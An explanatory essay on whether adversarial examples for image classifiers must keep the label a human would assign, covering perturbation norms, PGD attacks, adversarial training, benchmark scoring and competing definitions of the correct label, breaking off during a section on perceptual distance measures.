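# Whether adversarial examples must preserve the label a human would assign

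## What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input built to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Most research concerns image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed list, such as "panda", "horse" or "ship". A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, its parameters, until its answers agree with the labels that people have given to many thousands of pictures. An attacker takes a picture that the trained model classifies correctly and adds a small, calculated amount to each of the picture's numbers. Researchers call these amounts a perturbation.

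Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), and built one for every picture they tried. In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a photograph of a panda that the network GoogLeNet classified correctly and shifted its colour values by about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. The new picture looked the same, but the network classified it as a gibbon.

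Here the model is wrong, because the picture still shows a panda. But suppose the calculated change had given the animal a gibbon's face and arms, so that anyone seeing the picture for the first time would call it a gibbon. "Gibbon" would then be a good answer, but the usual test would still count it as an error, because it compares the model's answer with the original label, the correct label of the picture before the change. The changed picture also has a current label, which researchers can estimate by asking people who have not seen the original. If the two labels agree, the change is label-preserving. A changed picture is a valid example if people still give it the original label.

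The two labels sometimes differ. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran a standard attack on a photograph of a horse from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and people no longer agreed that the result was a horse. This raises the question of whether a model that also stops labeling the image a horse has made a mistake.

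Early work assumed that small changes to an image preserve its label. Szegedy and colleagues expected a good network to withstand such changes because a "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image". Goodfellow and colleagues made the assumption more explicit by comparing their method to a "labeler that copies labels from nearby points". Researchers copy labels mostly because of cost. Goodfellow (2018) explained in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that paying people to label every attacked image is slow and expensive, so researchers reuse the label of the closest image that already has one. Whether that label is correct depends on how closeness is defined.

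### Measuring the size of a change

A norm measures the size of a perturbation as a single number. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) lists three widely used norms. The ℓ0 norm is the number of values that changed. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm ("l-infinity") is the largest change to any value.

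Take a grey picture of only four pixels, each with the value 100 on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and change it in three ways:

| Change to the four values | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3, 0, −4, 0 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| +4, +4, +4, +4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| +100, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

The single bright dot in the last row is the smallest change under ℓ0 but by far the largest under ℓ∞. Under ℓ∞, a faint brightening of the whole picture is no larger than a change to two pixels.

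A perturbation budget is the largest perturbation an attack may make. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public ranking of models with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Researchers rescale colour values from the original range of 0 to 255 to a range of 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale becomes 1/255. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets each value move up or down by at most eight steps. A value of 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108, and a value of 3 anywhere from 0 to 11, since values can't go below 0.

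Eight steps out of 255 is a small change for one pixel, but the budget doesn't limit how many pixels change. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. If every value changes by eight steps, the ℓ2 size of the change is about 1.74, more than three times the 0.5 that RobustBench allows in its separate ℓ2 ranking. Goodfellow nevertheless favoured ℓ∞ for pictures, because it stops an attacker from concentrating the whole change in a few pixels and so erasing a pen stroke or drawing a new one. Croce and colleagues took their budgets from earlier papers, which had chosen them so that the true label "should stay the same". The ranking procedure doesn't check that it does.

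### How an attack finds the change

Random noise of this size seldom fools a model. An attack works because it changes all the values in a coordinated way. Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a simple classifier that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Raising every value with a positive weight by a small amount ε, and lowering every value with a negative weight by ε, increases the total by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. With ε = 0.03 and m = 0.1, the total rises by 0.012 for four values and by 9.2 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, even though the ℓ∞ size of the change is 0.03 in both cases.

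For a neural network the attacker replaces the weights with the gradient of the loss. The loss, written L(θ, x, y), is a number that is large when a model with parameters θ gives picture x a low probability of having label y. Its gradient with respect to x tells the attacker, for each colour value, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step of size ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and corrects the course at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. In their notation, lightly adapted, one step is

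xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ]

Here xₜ is the picture after t steps, α is the step size, ∇ₓL is the gradient, and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the permitted range back to its edge.

Bartoldson and colleagues used a budget of 8/255, a step of 2/255 and ten steps. A colour value that starts at 100 must therefore stay between 92 and 108. The attack first adds a random amount within the budget, such as 3, which gives 103. While the gradient is positive, the next two steps raise the value to 105 and then 107. A third step would raise it to 109, so the projection sets it back to 108. If the gradient later changes sign because the other 3,071 values have moved, the value starts to fall. Ten steps of 2 are enough to cross the whole range.

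The label y in the formula remains the original label throughout. PGD searches within the budget for an image that minimizes the model's probability for that label, and no term in the formula depends on what the altered image shows.

### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

The main defence uses the attack as a source of training material. Mądry and colleagues described adversarial training as a single problem with two layers:

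min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of perturbations within the budget, and δ is one of them. The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the worst permitted change to a training picture. The outer minimisation is the training, which looks for parameters that keep the loss low on those worst cases. In practice the two alternate. For each batch of pictures, the trainer runs PGD and then adjusts the parameters so that the model gives the altered pictures their original labels. This makes training slow. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a ten-step attack makes each round take nine times as much computation.

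A model that resists one attack may still fail against a better one, and for years new defences kept failing this way. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces part of the problem to PGD. Its fixed step size can stall the search, and the gradient of its usual loss shrinks to zero when a model is extremely confident. Multiplying a model's output scores by a constant can therefore make the attack fail without changing any of the model's answers. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn, each on the pictures for which the earlier ones failed. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that rescaling does not affect. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the answer. The last, Square Attack, queries the model repeatedly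 and uses no gradients. Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and, in all but two cases, found lower robustness than the original papers had reported.

Such a test produces a robust-accuracy score, the share of test pictures that the model classifies correctly both unaltered and under every attack tried. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% on CIFAR-10 in 2017 against their strongest attack. Of the CIFAR-10 models that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) took from the RobustBench ranking, the most robust scores 75.28% under AutoAttack and 93.6% on unaltered pictures. The best ordinary model scores 99.5% on unaltered pictures. The method has changed little, and *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) still uses the 8/255 budget, ten-step PGD and AutoAttack.

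Croce and colleagues describe a score of this kind as an upper bound, because a stronger attack could only lower it. This is right as long as the original label remains correct. If an attack has changed what the picture shows, the score can also be too low, because a person looking at the picture would accept some of the answers counted as failures.

### Label-preserving, imperceptible and natural

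Descriptions of adversarial examples often conflate three distinct properties: looking natural, being indistinguishable by eye from another input, and keeping the label a human would assign. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for example, opens by defining an adversarial example as a natural-looking input and, a few sentences later, describes pairs of pictures that the eye cannot tell apart.

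An imperceptible change is one that people do not notice. If human judgement settles the correct label, such a change keeps the label, because people have no grounds to name two pictures differently if they look identical. A noticeable change can keep the label too. In one experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues let every pixel move by a quarter of the full range from black to white. The change was obvious, but people still read the digits easily, while a simple classifier got 99.9% of them wrong. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) reports a study of 349 people, about 90% of whom could still recognise CIFAR-10 pictures with up to about 146 of their 1,024 pixels distorted.

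An image can be visibly perturbed and still be a fair test of a classifier. Goodfellow called it a common misconception that researchers keep perturbations small to hide them. He argued that the limit on perturbation size should be as large as possible without changing the image's class, so that the test covers as many inputs as possible.

Natural appearance is also separate from how noticeable a change is and whether it preserves the label. Shifting all the hues in a photograph can turn a red car blue. The result still looks like an ordinary photograph of a car, though the difference is obvious beside the original. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), changes to hue and saturation alone can push a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 below 10%. The same hue shift would change the correct label for a picture of a tomato if the labels were "ripe" and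 "unripe". Redrawing a 4 as a well-formed 9 also changes the label, and the result still looks natural.

Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, place an altered panda image of this kind outside the set of natural photographs because it is a photograph plus calculated noise, although a person sees only a panda. Software can often detect such noise. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) found that simple detection algorithms catch AutoAttack's changes at 8/255 almost every time.

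Of the three properties, the formal definition in Petersen and Zech requires only that the label stay the same. They assume a ground-truth classifier g, standing for a human judge, which returns 1 for one class, −1 for the other and 0 for a picture that shows neither. A changed picture x′ counts as an adversarial example to x only if it lies within the budget, the model is right about x and wrong about x′, and g(x) × g(x′) is greater than zero, which means the judge puts both pictures in the same class. Other definitions omit the condition on g or don't require a starting picture.

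### What depends on the label

Suppose a developer proves that a model keeps its answer under every change within 8/255. This helps security wherever the answer should stay the same. But if one of the permitted changes turns a horse into something else, the proof shows that the model will be wrong about the altered picture. Real attackers also have no reason to stay within the limit. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) concludes that the small-perturbation rules do not capture real security concerns, and Goodfellow called working under them a toy game, useful for basic research.

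Excluding invalid examples also changes benchmark scores. The best model of Bartoldson and colleagues misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures, for a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Three members of the research team and the AI model GPT-4 then tried to label those 2,629 pictures, and based on their answers the researchers judged 727 invalid. Without these, the score is 79.49%. The exact figure deserves caution because the judges were few, hardly independent, and looked only at pictures the model had got wrong. Still, the correction of almost six points is about twice the improvement that the same paper reports over the previous record.

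A change of label may even be desirable when the goal is explanation. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), each perturbation looks like noise on its own, but averaging the perturbations from several networks for the same picture revealed frog-shaped features that people could recognise. A picture with a frog added is a poor test of whether a model can still recognise the original object, but it may be a good counterfactual explanation, which is a nearby input with a different output that helps someone understand the model's original answer.

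## Deciding which label counts as correct

A model makes a mistake when its answer differs from the correct label, so every definition of an adversarial example depends on where that label comes from. Goodfellow, who coined the term, wrote in 2018 that the field had no agreed definition. He preferred one that covers any input an attacker designs to make a model err, and that requires neither a starting image nor a perturbation budget. One of his examples was a phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading image model tagged only as "material". The photograph was unaltered, but it counted because he had looked for an unusual setting that would fool the model.

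Under this definition, a failed attack still produces an adversarial example. Goodfellow intended this so that researchers could measure a model's error rate on adversarial examples. *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), a survey of attacks on image classifiers, counts only successful attacks, which makes the error rate 100% for every model. Under either definition, someone still has to determine the correct label for the new input.

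### Three things to compare the answer with

In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sorted the definitions then in use by what the model's answer to the changed input is compared with. Let h(x) be the model's answer to an input x, c(x) the correct label of x, and x′ the changed input. We can compare h(x′) with the model's earlier answer h(x), the original label c(x), or the current label c(x′). Each choice gives a different risk, which is the probability that a randomly drawn input x has some x′ within the budget for which the two compared values differ.

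| Name | Condition | Average number of changes needed in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-change risk | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | 10 |
| Corrupted-instance risk | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | 7.75 |
| Error-region risk | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | 1 |

The three conditions coincide if the model was right about x and the change kept the label, because h(x), c(x) and c(x′) are then equal. Without those two assumptions, the conditions can differ greatly. Diochnos and colleagues showed this with rules that require several features at once. Suppose a permit requires two particular documents, but the model has wrongly learned to require those two and eighteen others. Each applicant has each document with probability one half, and an attacker may add or remove documents one at a time.

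The model refuses nearly everyone. To change its answer, the attacker must supply every missing document that its rule requires, which takes ten changes on average. Making the answer wrong takes only one change on average, because an applicant needs just two documents to qualify. A quarter of applicants already hold both, and the model wrongly refuses almost all of them without any attack. Half lack one and a quarter lack both. Once the attacker supplies what they lack, they qualify and the model still refuses them. A tester who checked only for changed answers would think this model very robust. Diochnos and colleagues found that Find-S, a standard learning algorithm, often produces overlong rules of this kind.

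The comparison can also be unfair to a good model. A model that agrees with c everywhere has zero error-region risk, but its risk under the other two conditions can be large because its answer changes whenever the correct label does. Diochnos and colleagues therefore define risk as error-region risk and treat the other two as possible estimates of it when c(x′) is unavailable. The robust-accuracy scores on public rankings are such estimates, based on corrupted-instance risk.

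### An oracle that may answer "no label"

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines the correct label as the output of an oracle O, an idealised source that returns the true label of any possible input, or the symbol ⊥ if no label fits. For handwritten digits, the oracle represents people, who may call an image any digit or none. In the broadest sense, an adversarial example for a model f is any input x* that someone has built so that f(x*) ≠ O(x*).

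This definition is hard to use because someone must consult the oracle about every new input. Researchers have mostly worked with a narrower one, which Tramèr and colleagues call a sensitivity-based example. It starts from an input x that the model classifies correctly and has two conditions:

- f(x*) ≠ f(x)
- the distance between x* and x is at most ε

The conditions no longer include the oracle, but they rely on the assumption that every change of size ε or less leaves O(x*) equal to O(x).

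When the assumption fails, a second kind of error becomes possible within the same budget. An invariance-based example also starts from a correctly classified input and stays within ε, but f(x*) = f(x) while O(x*) is a different label other than ⊥. For example, a few strokes turn a 3 into a 5, and the model still classifies it as a 3. The budget is needed here too, because without it an attacker who starts from a 3 could submit any ordinary 8 that the model misclassifies as a 3.

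The answer ⊥ needs separate treatment because most classifiers must always pick a class. Under a literal reading of the broad definition, every deliberately produced smear is an adversarial example for these classifiers. Tramèr and colleagues avoid this by requiring a model to agree with the oracle only on inputs that the oracle can label. Petersen and Zech similarly exclude pictures that their human judge would put in neither class.

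### Four cases and three scores

For a picture that the model classified correctly before the attack, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Model's answer stays the same | Model's answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Label kept** | Correct | Error (sensitivity-based example) |
| **Label changed** | Error (invariance-based example) | Correct if the new answer is the current label |

The last cell also covers a fifth possibility. If an attack makes a horse look like a deer and the model answers "truck", the model is wrong whichever label the tester uses.

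Suppose an attack alters 100 pictures that the model had classified correctly, and people who have not seen the originals then label the altered versions. They give 80 pictures the original label, and the model classifies 60 of these correctly and 20 incorrectly. They give the other 20 pictures a new label, and the model gives the same new label to 12 of these and the original label to 8.

The model scores 68% by the original labels, which count as correct the 60 pictures it got right among those whose label didn't change and the 8 on which it missed a change. It scores 72% by the current labels, which count the 12 pictures on which it followed the change instead of those 8. If the tester excludes all 20 pictures whose label changed, the model scores 75%, or 60 out of 80. A model that always agreed with people would score 100% by the second and third methods but only 80% by the original labels.

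How a tester looks for invalid pictures also affects the score. Bartoldson and colleagues checked only the pictures their model got wrong according to the original labels. In the example, that would mean checking the 20 and the 12. Removing the 12 leaves 68 correct answers out of 88, or 77%, higher than any of the three scores above. The 8 missed changes still count as correct because nobody checked them.

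Even the scores of 72% and 75% may be too high. Researchers usually stop attacking a picture once the model's answer has moved away from the original label. For the 12 pictures on which the model followed a real change, a different alteration within the budget might have kept the label and fooled the model. Relabelling the pictures that an attack found cannot reveal such an alteration. Estimating error-region risk properly would require an attack that searches for disagreement with the current label.

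### The data distribution as the standard

An oracle is an idealisation, so researchers need something real to stand in for it. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, use the data distribution p, the process that produces inputs together with their labels. An altered input x̃, made from an input with label y, is an adversarial example if

f(x̃) ≠ y, but p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′

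In words, the model no longer answers y although y is still the most probable label for the altered input.

Stutz and colleagues illustrate their definition with a task in which each input is a single number. Two classes are equally common. Every input in class 1 is 0, and every input in class −1 is ε. A model that puts the boundary halfway between them classifies every input correctly. But an attacker who can change inputs by up to ε can move an input from 0 to ε. The model then predicts −1, which the usual test counts as an error. No model can do better than 50% on that test, because an input at ε looks the same whether it started there or was moved from 0. Under Stutz and colleagues' definition, the moved input is not an adversarial example, because label 1 has probability zero at ε.

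Stutz and colleagues used the same reasoning against an argument by Tsipras and colleagues that some tasks make it impossible for a model to be both accurate and robust. In a simplified version of that task, an input has two features. The first matches the label nine times in ten. The second has a mean of +3 for one class and −3 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The attacker may shift the second feature by 6, enough to move it from one class's mean to the other's. The shifted input is now far more likely to belong to the other class, so Stutz and colleagues do not accept it as an adversarial example, and they doubt that the conflict between accuracy and robustness carries over to real data. They add that this depends on their definition of an adversarial example. The original argument is still mathematically correct if the model's job is to recover the label from before the shift.

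However, the definition doesn't cover inputs that the data distribution never produces, because p(y | x̃) has no value there. This is a serious gap, since most attacked pictures are of this kind. For example, in a collection of handwritten characters, certain background pixels are always black, so an attack that lightens them at all creates a picture with probability zero. Stutz and colleagues found that ordinary attacks do leave the set of natural pictures, and they restrict the definition to inputs with a probability above zero, which excludes the altered panda picture that a network classified as a gibbon.

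Petersen and Zech avoid this gap by using a human judge, because a person can still name what such a picture shows. A model can therefore correctly label every input the data distribution produces and still have adversarial examples, all of them among inputs the distribution does not produce.

Applying the definition also requires some knowledge of p. Stutz and colleagues trained a separate image generator for each class and searched its outputs for classifier errors, assuming that a generator trained only on 5s will produce 5s. When they used one generator for all classes, the search crossed class boundaries even with the budget cut to a third. Training a model on the resulting images slightly lowered its accuracy on ordinary printed and handwritten characters, because some of those images had the wrong label.

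### People as the standard

The other candidate is human judgement. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, a framework for testing altered pictures on people, define the correct label as the one that human annotators choose most often. Their definition is for "unrestricted" attacks, which have no pixel budget and may, for example, recolour an object. It assumes that the original picture has exactly one correct label and that the model gives it. The altered picture must then meet three conditions:

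- its most common human label is the same as the original's
- the model's answer differs from that label
- people rate it, on average, as looking hardly more modified than untouched pictures do

The third condition is about whether a picture looks tampered with when people see it on its own, so a red car recoloured blue can pass. Each picture is also assumed to have a single correct label. Otherwise, if a photograph showed both a dog and a ball, an attacker could push the model from one valid answer to the other and claim success.

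Taking the most common label as correct ignores how many people agreed on it. If 98 of 100 people call a picture a horse before the attack and 45 do afterwards, while 40 say deer and 15 say dog, the label counts as preserved. Tramèr and colleagues used a stricter rule when they asked people about altered digits, accepting a new label only if 70% agreed on it. Under that rule, the altered horse picture would have no label. Neither rule is wrong, but a tester will find more valid examples with the first than with the second.

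Goodfellow objects to defining truth by human judgment. People make mistakes and fall for optical illusions, and he would like machines to be harder to fool than people are. Few people can recognise a dhole, a wild dog that is one of the thousand ImageNet classes, but a photograph of a dhole shows a dhole whatever they call it. He thinks an adversarial example departs from an absolute standard of correct behaviour, and that human labels are at best a good approximation of that standard.

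Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, argue against defining the correct label as whatever people answer. Under that definition, no adversarial example could fool a person, because the person's answer would always be correct. They draw an analogy to deciding whether a number is prime, a question with an objective answer that people in a hurry often get wrong.

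The argument refutes the idea that any person's answer is correct, but it is weaker against a standard based on what people conclude when they have time to look. Under that standard, a hurried viewer can be wrong. Elsayed and colleagues relied on this difference themselves. They showed people altered pictures for less than a tenth of a second, and made the changes small enough that someone with unlimited time would still see the original class.

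Goodfellow's example, a photograph of a dhole, is harder to label, but the photograph is unaltered, so its correct label is the animal that was photographed. Once an attacker has changed the pixels, the picture may no longer correspond to any real scene. Elsayed and colleagues say that defining the true class of such an image is philosophically difficult, and in practice they use the label that people gave the original.

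That fallback can be defended on the principle that a photograph of a horse remains a photograph of a horse however much someone alters it, and that the model's job is to identify what was originally photographed. Corrupted-instance risk measures error by this standard. The standard suits a car approaching a stop sign on which somebody has pasted a picture of another sign, because the driver still needs to know to stop. But the task becomes impossible when the change is large enough to erase the evidence of the original label, as it is for the number that moves from 0 to ε. If the model's job is instead to name what the altered picture shows, there is little to judge its answer against except what careful viewers would call the picture. Human judgement is therefore the best available standard for ordinary object classes, and expert judgement is the best for classes as fine-grained as dholes.

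### Attackers with no starting picture

The argument so far has assumed an original input whose label can be kept or lost. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* sorts attackers into five situations by what they are free to submit, and many of these attackers have no original. In two of the situations, the attacker is given an input and must alter it. The first requires an indistinguishable change, which nobody can notice, and the researchers could not find a convincing real attack that required one. The second requires a content-preserving change, which may be obvious as long as the content survives. For example, someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past software that looks for copyrighted video, but viewers will tolerate cropped edges.

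In the other three situations, the attacker can build the input from scratch. In one, the input only has to avoid suspicion, as when people on a banned list disguise their faces to get past both a camera and a guard. In another, it must carry certain content, as a spam message must carry its advertisement. In the third, the input is unconstrained, as when a thief can hold anything in front of a stolen phone that unlocks by face recognition.

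These cases have no original label, so the sensitivity-based definition cannot apply, but the model can still be wrong. A spam filter errs if it passes an unsolicited advertisement, whether the spammer edited an old message or wrote a new one. The spammer has a reason to keep the message spam, since a message without the advertisement may get through the filter but is of no use to them.

Even an attacker who has a starting picture may submit it unchanged. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* describes a test set attack, in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Every model with a test error above zero is vulnerable, and defences that lower ordinary accuracy make the attack easier. Definitions that require a correctly classified original exclude such attacks. Fenaux and Kerschbaum reserve the term "grounded" for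 adversarial examples made from a harmless original. They wrote in 2024 that the complaint about research on abstract, hypothetical attacks "still partially holds".

### Labels that nobody can see

In the spam and phone cases, the correct label depends partly on facts about the world, and for computer programs it depends entirely on them. A program is malware because of what it does when it runs, and no panel could settle whether it is malware by looking at its bytes. The size of a change to the file is also a poor guide to whether the label changes. Changing one instruction can make a malicious program harmless, while sophisticated malware authors routinely encrypt the harmful part of a program and vary the routine that decrypts it, which changes much of the file without changing what the program does. Goodfellow therefore suggests that research on malware detection should study changes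 to code that preserve what the code does.

Loan applications are harder still, because a lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay, and people who read the form can only guess. Suppose the stated income rises from 30,000 to 36,000 and the lender's model switches from "will default" to "will repay". If the applicant has found a better job, the chance of repayment may have improved, and the correct label may have changed too. If the applicant has lied, the chance of repayment has not changed, and the same switch may be an error.

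The two forms are identical, so an oracle that sees only the form cannot label both correctly. A definition based on the data distribution assigns both forms the most common outcome among past applicants with those figures. That label is reasonable for the honest applicant, but the original label is a better guide for the liar because the true income is still 30,000. A tester therefore has to decide whether a changed number represents a real change in the applicant or a false statement before asking which label is correct.

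### What label preservation is for

A model can be wrong about an altered input whether or not the alteration changed the label a human would assign. If a horse now looks like a deer, "truck" is an error, and so is "3" for a digit that has become a 5. An adversarial example in the broad sense requires only an error against the current label. If the alteration preserved the label, researchers know the current label without asking anyone again. When the model was also right about the original, a computer can mark any changed answer as wrong and any unchanged answer as right.

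Adversarial training depends more than testing does on the assumption that altered pictures keep their original labels, because it reuses those labels for far more pictures than people could check. If a change has altered the correct label, training teaches the model a wrong answer.

How safe it is to assume that an altered input keeps its label depends on the reason for assuming it. If a malware author only re-encrypts a program, the program is still malware, because it runs the same instructions once decrypted. There is no comparable argument that a photograph keeps its label whenever the changes to its pixels stay within a set limit. Whoever sets the limit is predicting what people will see, and the prediction may hold for most pictures but fail for some.

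## Limiting how far an image may be changed

A distance limit lets researchers reuse the original label, but any other rule that preserves the label works as well. In *Structure-Preserving Transformation*, Peng, Zheng and Zhang (2018) let an attack drastically change the brightness of a handwritten digit, as long as pixels that start with the same grey level end with the same grey level. A white 7 on black may become a dark 7 on light grey. People can still read it, but on a public challenge such changes cut the accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 88.79% to 9.79%.

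A limit can fail by allowing changes that alter the label or by excluding changes that keep it. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) describe this using sufficient and necessary conditions in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*. Ideally, staying within the limit would be both sufficient, meaning that every image inside it still looks like the original to people, and necessary, meaning that every image that still looks like the original is inside it.

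### A distance that agrees with people

Tramèr and colleagues define what such a limit would require of the distance behind it. A distance is aligned with the oracle O if, for every picture x and all pictures x₁ and x₂,

O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x) together imply dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂)

In words, every picture that shares x's label must be nearer to x than any picture that doesn't. They also define the size of the smallest perturbation that gives x a different label:

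ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) is neither O(x) nor ⊥ }

Changes that leave the picture with no label at all do not count.

If the distance is misaligned at x, no budget can include every harmless change and exclude every change that alters the label. Suppose x shows a goldfinch, the smallest change that turns it into something else has size 10, and a harmless brightening has size 20. With a budget of 8, a model can pass the test and still get the brightened picture wrong. A budget of 25 covers the brightening, but it also covers the change of size 10, so a model passes only if it still answers "goldfinch" when the picture no longer shows one. A budget of 15 has both faults. Tramèr and colleagues argue more generally that with a budget below ε*(x), the model may remain too sensitive to harmless changes, and with a budget above it, robustness forces the model into invariance-based errors.

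Their two ImageNet examples show how easily this happens with ℓ2. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple is a change of size 19, and replacing a hermit crab with a strawberry is a change of size 22. Random noise of the same sizes, spread over the whole picture, is imperceptible. The ℓ2 norm can't distinguish replacing the object from adding noise because it sums squared changes regardless of where they occur. Changing every colour value by 0.5 in a patch of 22 × 22 pixels gives a size of about 19, and so does changing every value in a 224 × 224 photograph by about 0.05. Any collection of photographs with small objects has this problem, since a small ℓ2 change is enough to cover the object.

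Goodfellow found the same misordering among handwritten digits. In his comparison, a 7 and a 9 are only 3.21 apart in ℓ2, while noise that changes all 784 pixels of a digit by a quarter of the full range has size 7 and leaves the digit easy to read. ℓ∞ gives the right order, because the 7 and the 9 differ by 0.996 at some pixel and the noise changes each pixel by only 0.25. He concluded that some norms are better than others for "propagating labels". But ℓ∞ also fails for some pictures. Tramèr and colleagues cite a perturbation of 16/255 that makes a cat look like a shower-curtain print, another ImageNet class, while random noise of that size has no recognizable content. They also changed digits within ℓ∞ limits that researchers had used for certified models.

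### Why an aligned distance is as hard as the task

Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing a distance aligned with the oracle is as hard as constructing a classifier that always agrees with the oracle (Lemma 4).

With an aligned distance for CIFAR-10, ten labelled pictures, one from each class, would be enough to classify every picture correctly. Each new picture gets the label of the nearest labelled picture. If the new picture shows a ship, the labelled ship shares its label and the other nine pictures do not, so by the definition of alignment the labelled ship is nearest. The same reasoning works for every class.

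Given a perfect classifier f, we can define the distance between two pictures as 0 if f gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't. This distance is aligned because pictures with the same label are always nearer to each other than pictures with different labels.

The second half of the proof also shows that a tester would have little use for an aligned distance, because they could compare the model's answers with those of f instead. But the lemma applies only to a distance that orders every possible picture correctly. A budget can still be safe under a misaligned distance if it stays below ε*(x) for every picture tested, and one distance can make fewer ordering mistakes than another on the changes that matter for a task.

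### How people label pictures within a norm limit

Sharif and colleagues tested whether the norm limits then in use preserve the label a human would assign. They recruited 399 people online and asked them to choose one of ten labels for each of 25 pictures. Separate groups saw unaltered pictures, pictures altered to fool a network, and pictures altered by a similar amount to fool both a network and people. A team member edited the digits by hand while watching the network's output. For the photographs, an algorithm made the altered versions look more or less like the originals while keeping the norm of the change the same.

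| Limit | Unaltered | Altered to fool a network | Altered to fool people as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ℓ0: 4–5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 = 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ = 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages are the share of answers that matched the original label. People were almost as confident about the edited digits as about the untouched ones (4.19 against 4.47 on a five-point scale), so they probably saw a different digit clearly. For the photographs, confidence fell from about 4.4 to about 3, so many of the edited ones may have become hard to recognise rather than turned into something else.

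The limits for photographs were also generous by later standards. The ℓ2 limit of 6 is twelve times the 0.5 used in the RobustBench ranking, and the ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 is about three times 8/255. Sharif and colleagues accept that people might be impossible to fool at lower limits. But their study shows that ordinary attacks are a poor way to check whether a limit preserves human labels. At ℓ2 = 6, pictures made to fool a network lowered people's accuracy by only four points, while pictures made to fool people lowered it by 36.

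The norms also exclude harmless changes. Sharif and colleagues measured the changes in two CIFAR-sized pictures that had been slightly shifted and rotated. Nearly all of the 3,072 colour values had changed, and the changes measured at least 15.83 in ℓ2 and 0.87 in ℓ∞. No sensible limit could allow changes this large, because an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5 already lets an attacker turn every picture into the same uniform grey.

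### Measuring structure and perceived difference

Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of corresponding patches in two pictures. Its maximum score is 1, which means that the pictures are identical. It takes little compute, and an attack can follow its gradient. But Sharif and colleagues found that it can give low scores to pictures that look alike and high scores to pictures of different things. A picture of a horse and a slightly shifted and rotated copy scored only 0.36. Photographs of two different animals scored 0.89, while one of those photographs and a noisy copy of it scored 0.77. A portrait scored 0.95 against a version with another actor's face and 0.87 against a noisy version of itself, so a different person counted as closer than the same person with some noise, which violates alignment.

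Combining several measures doesn't necessarily help. Requiring an image to pass two measures still excludes every harmless change that either one excludes, while requiring it to pass only one of them still allows every harmful change that either one allows.

Learned perceptual image patch similarity, or LPIPS, uses a neural network to compare pictures. The network processes both pictures, and a program records the activations, the numbers that each layer passes on. The program scales the activations at each position to length one, adjusts for the size of the layer, and joins everything into one long list φ(x). The distance is the ℓ2 distance between the two lists:

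d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

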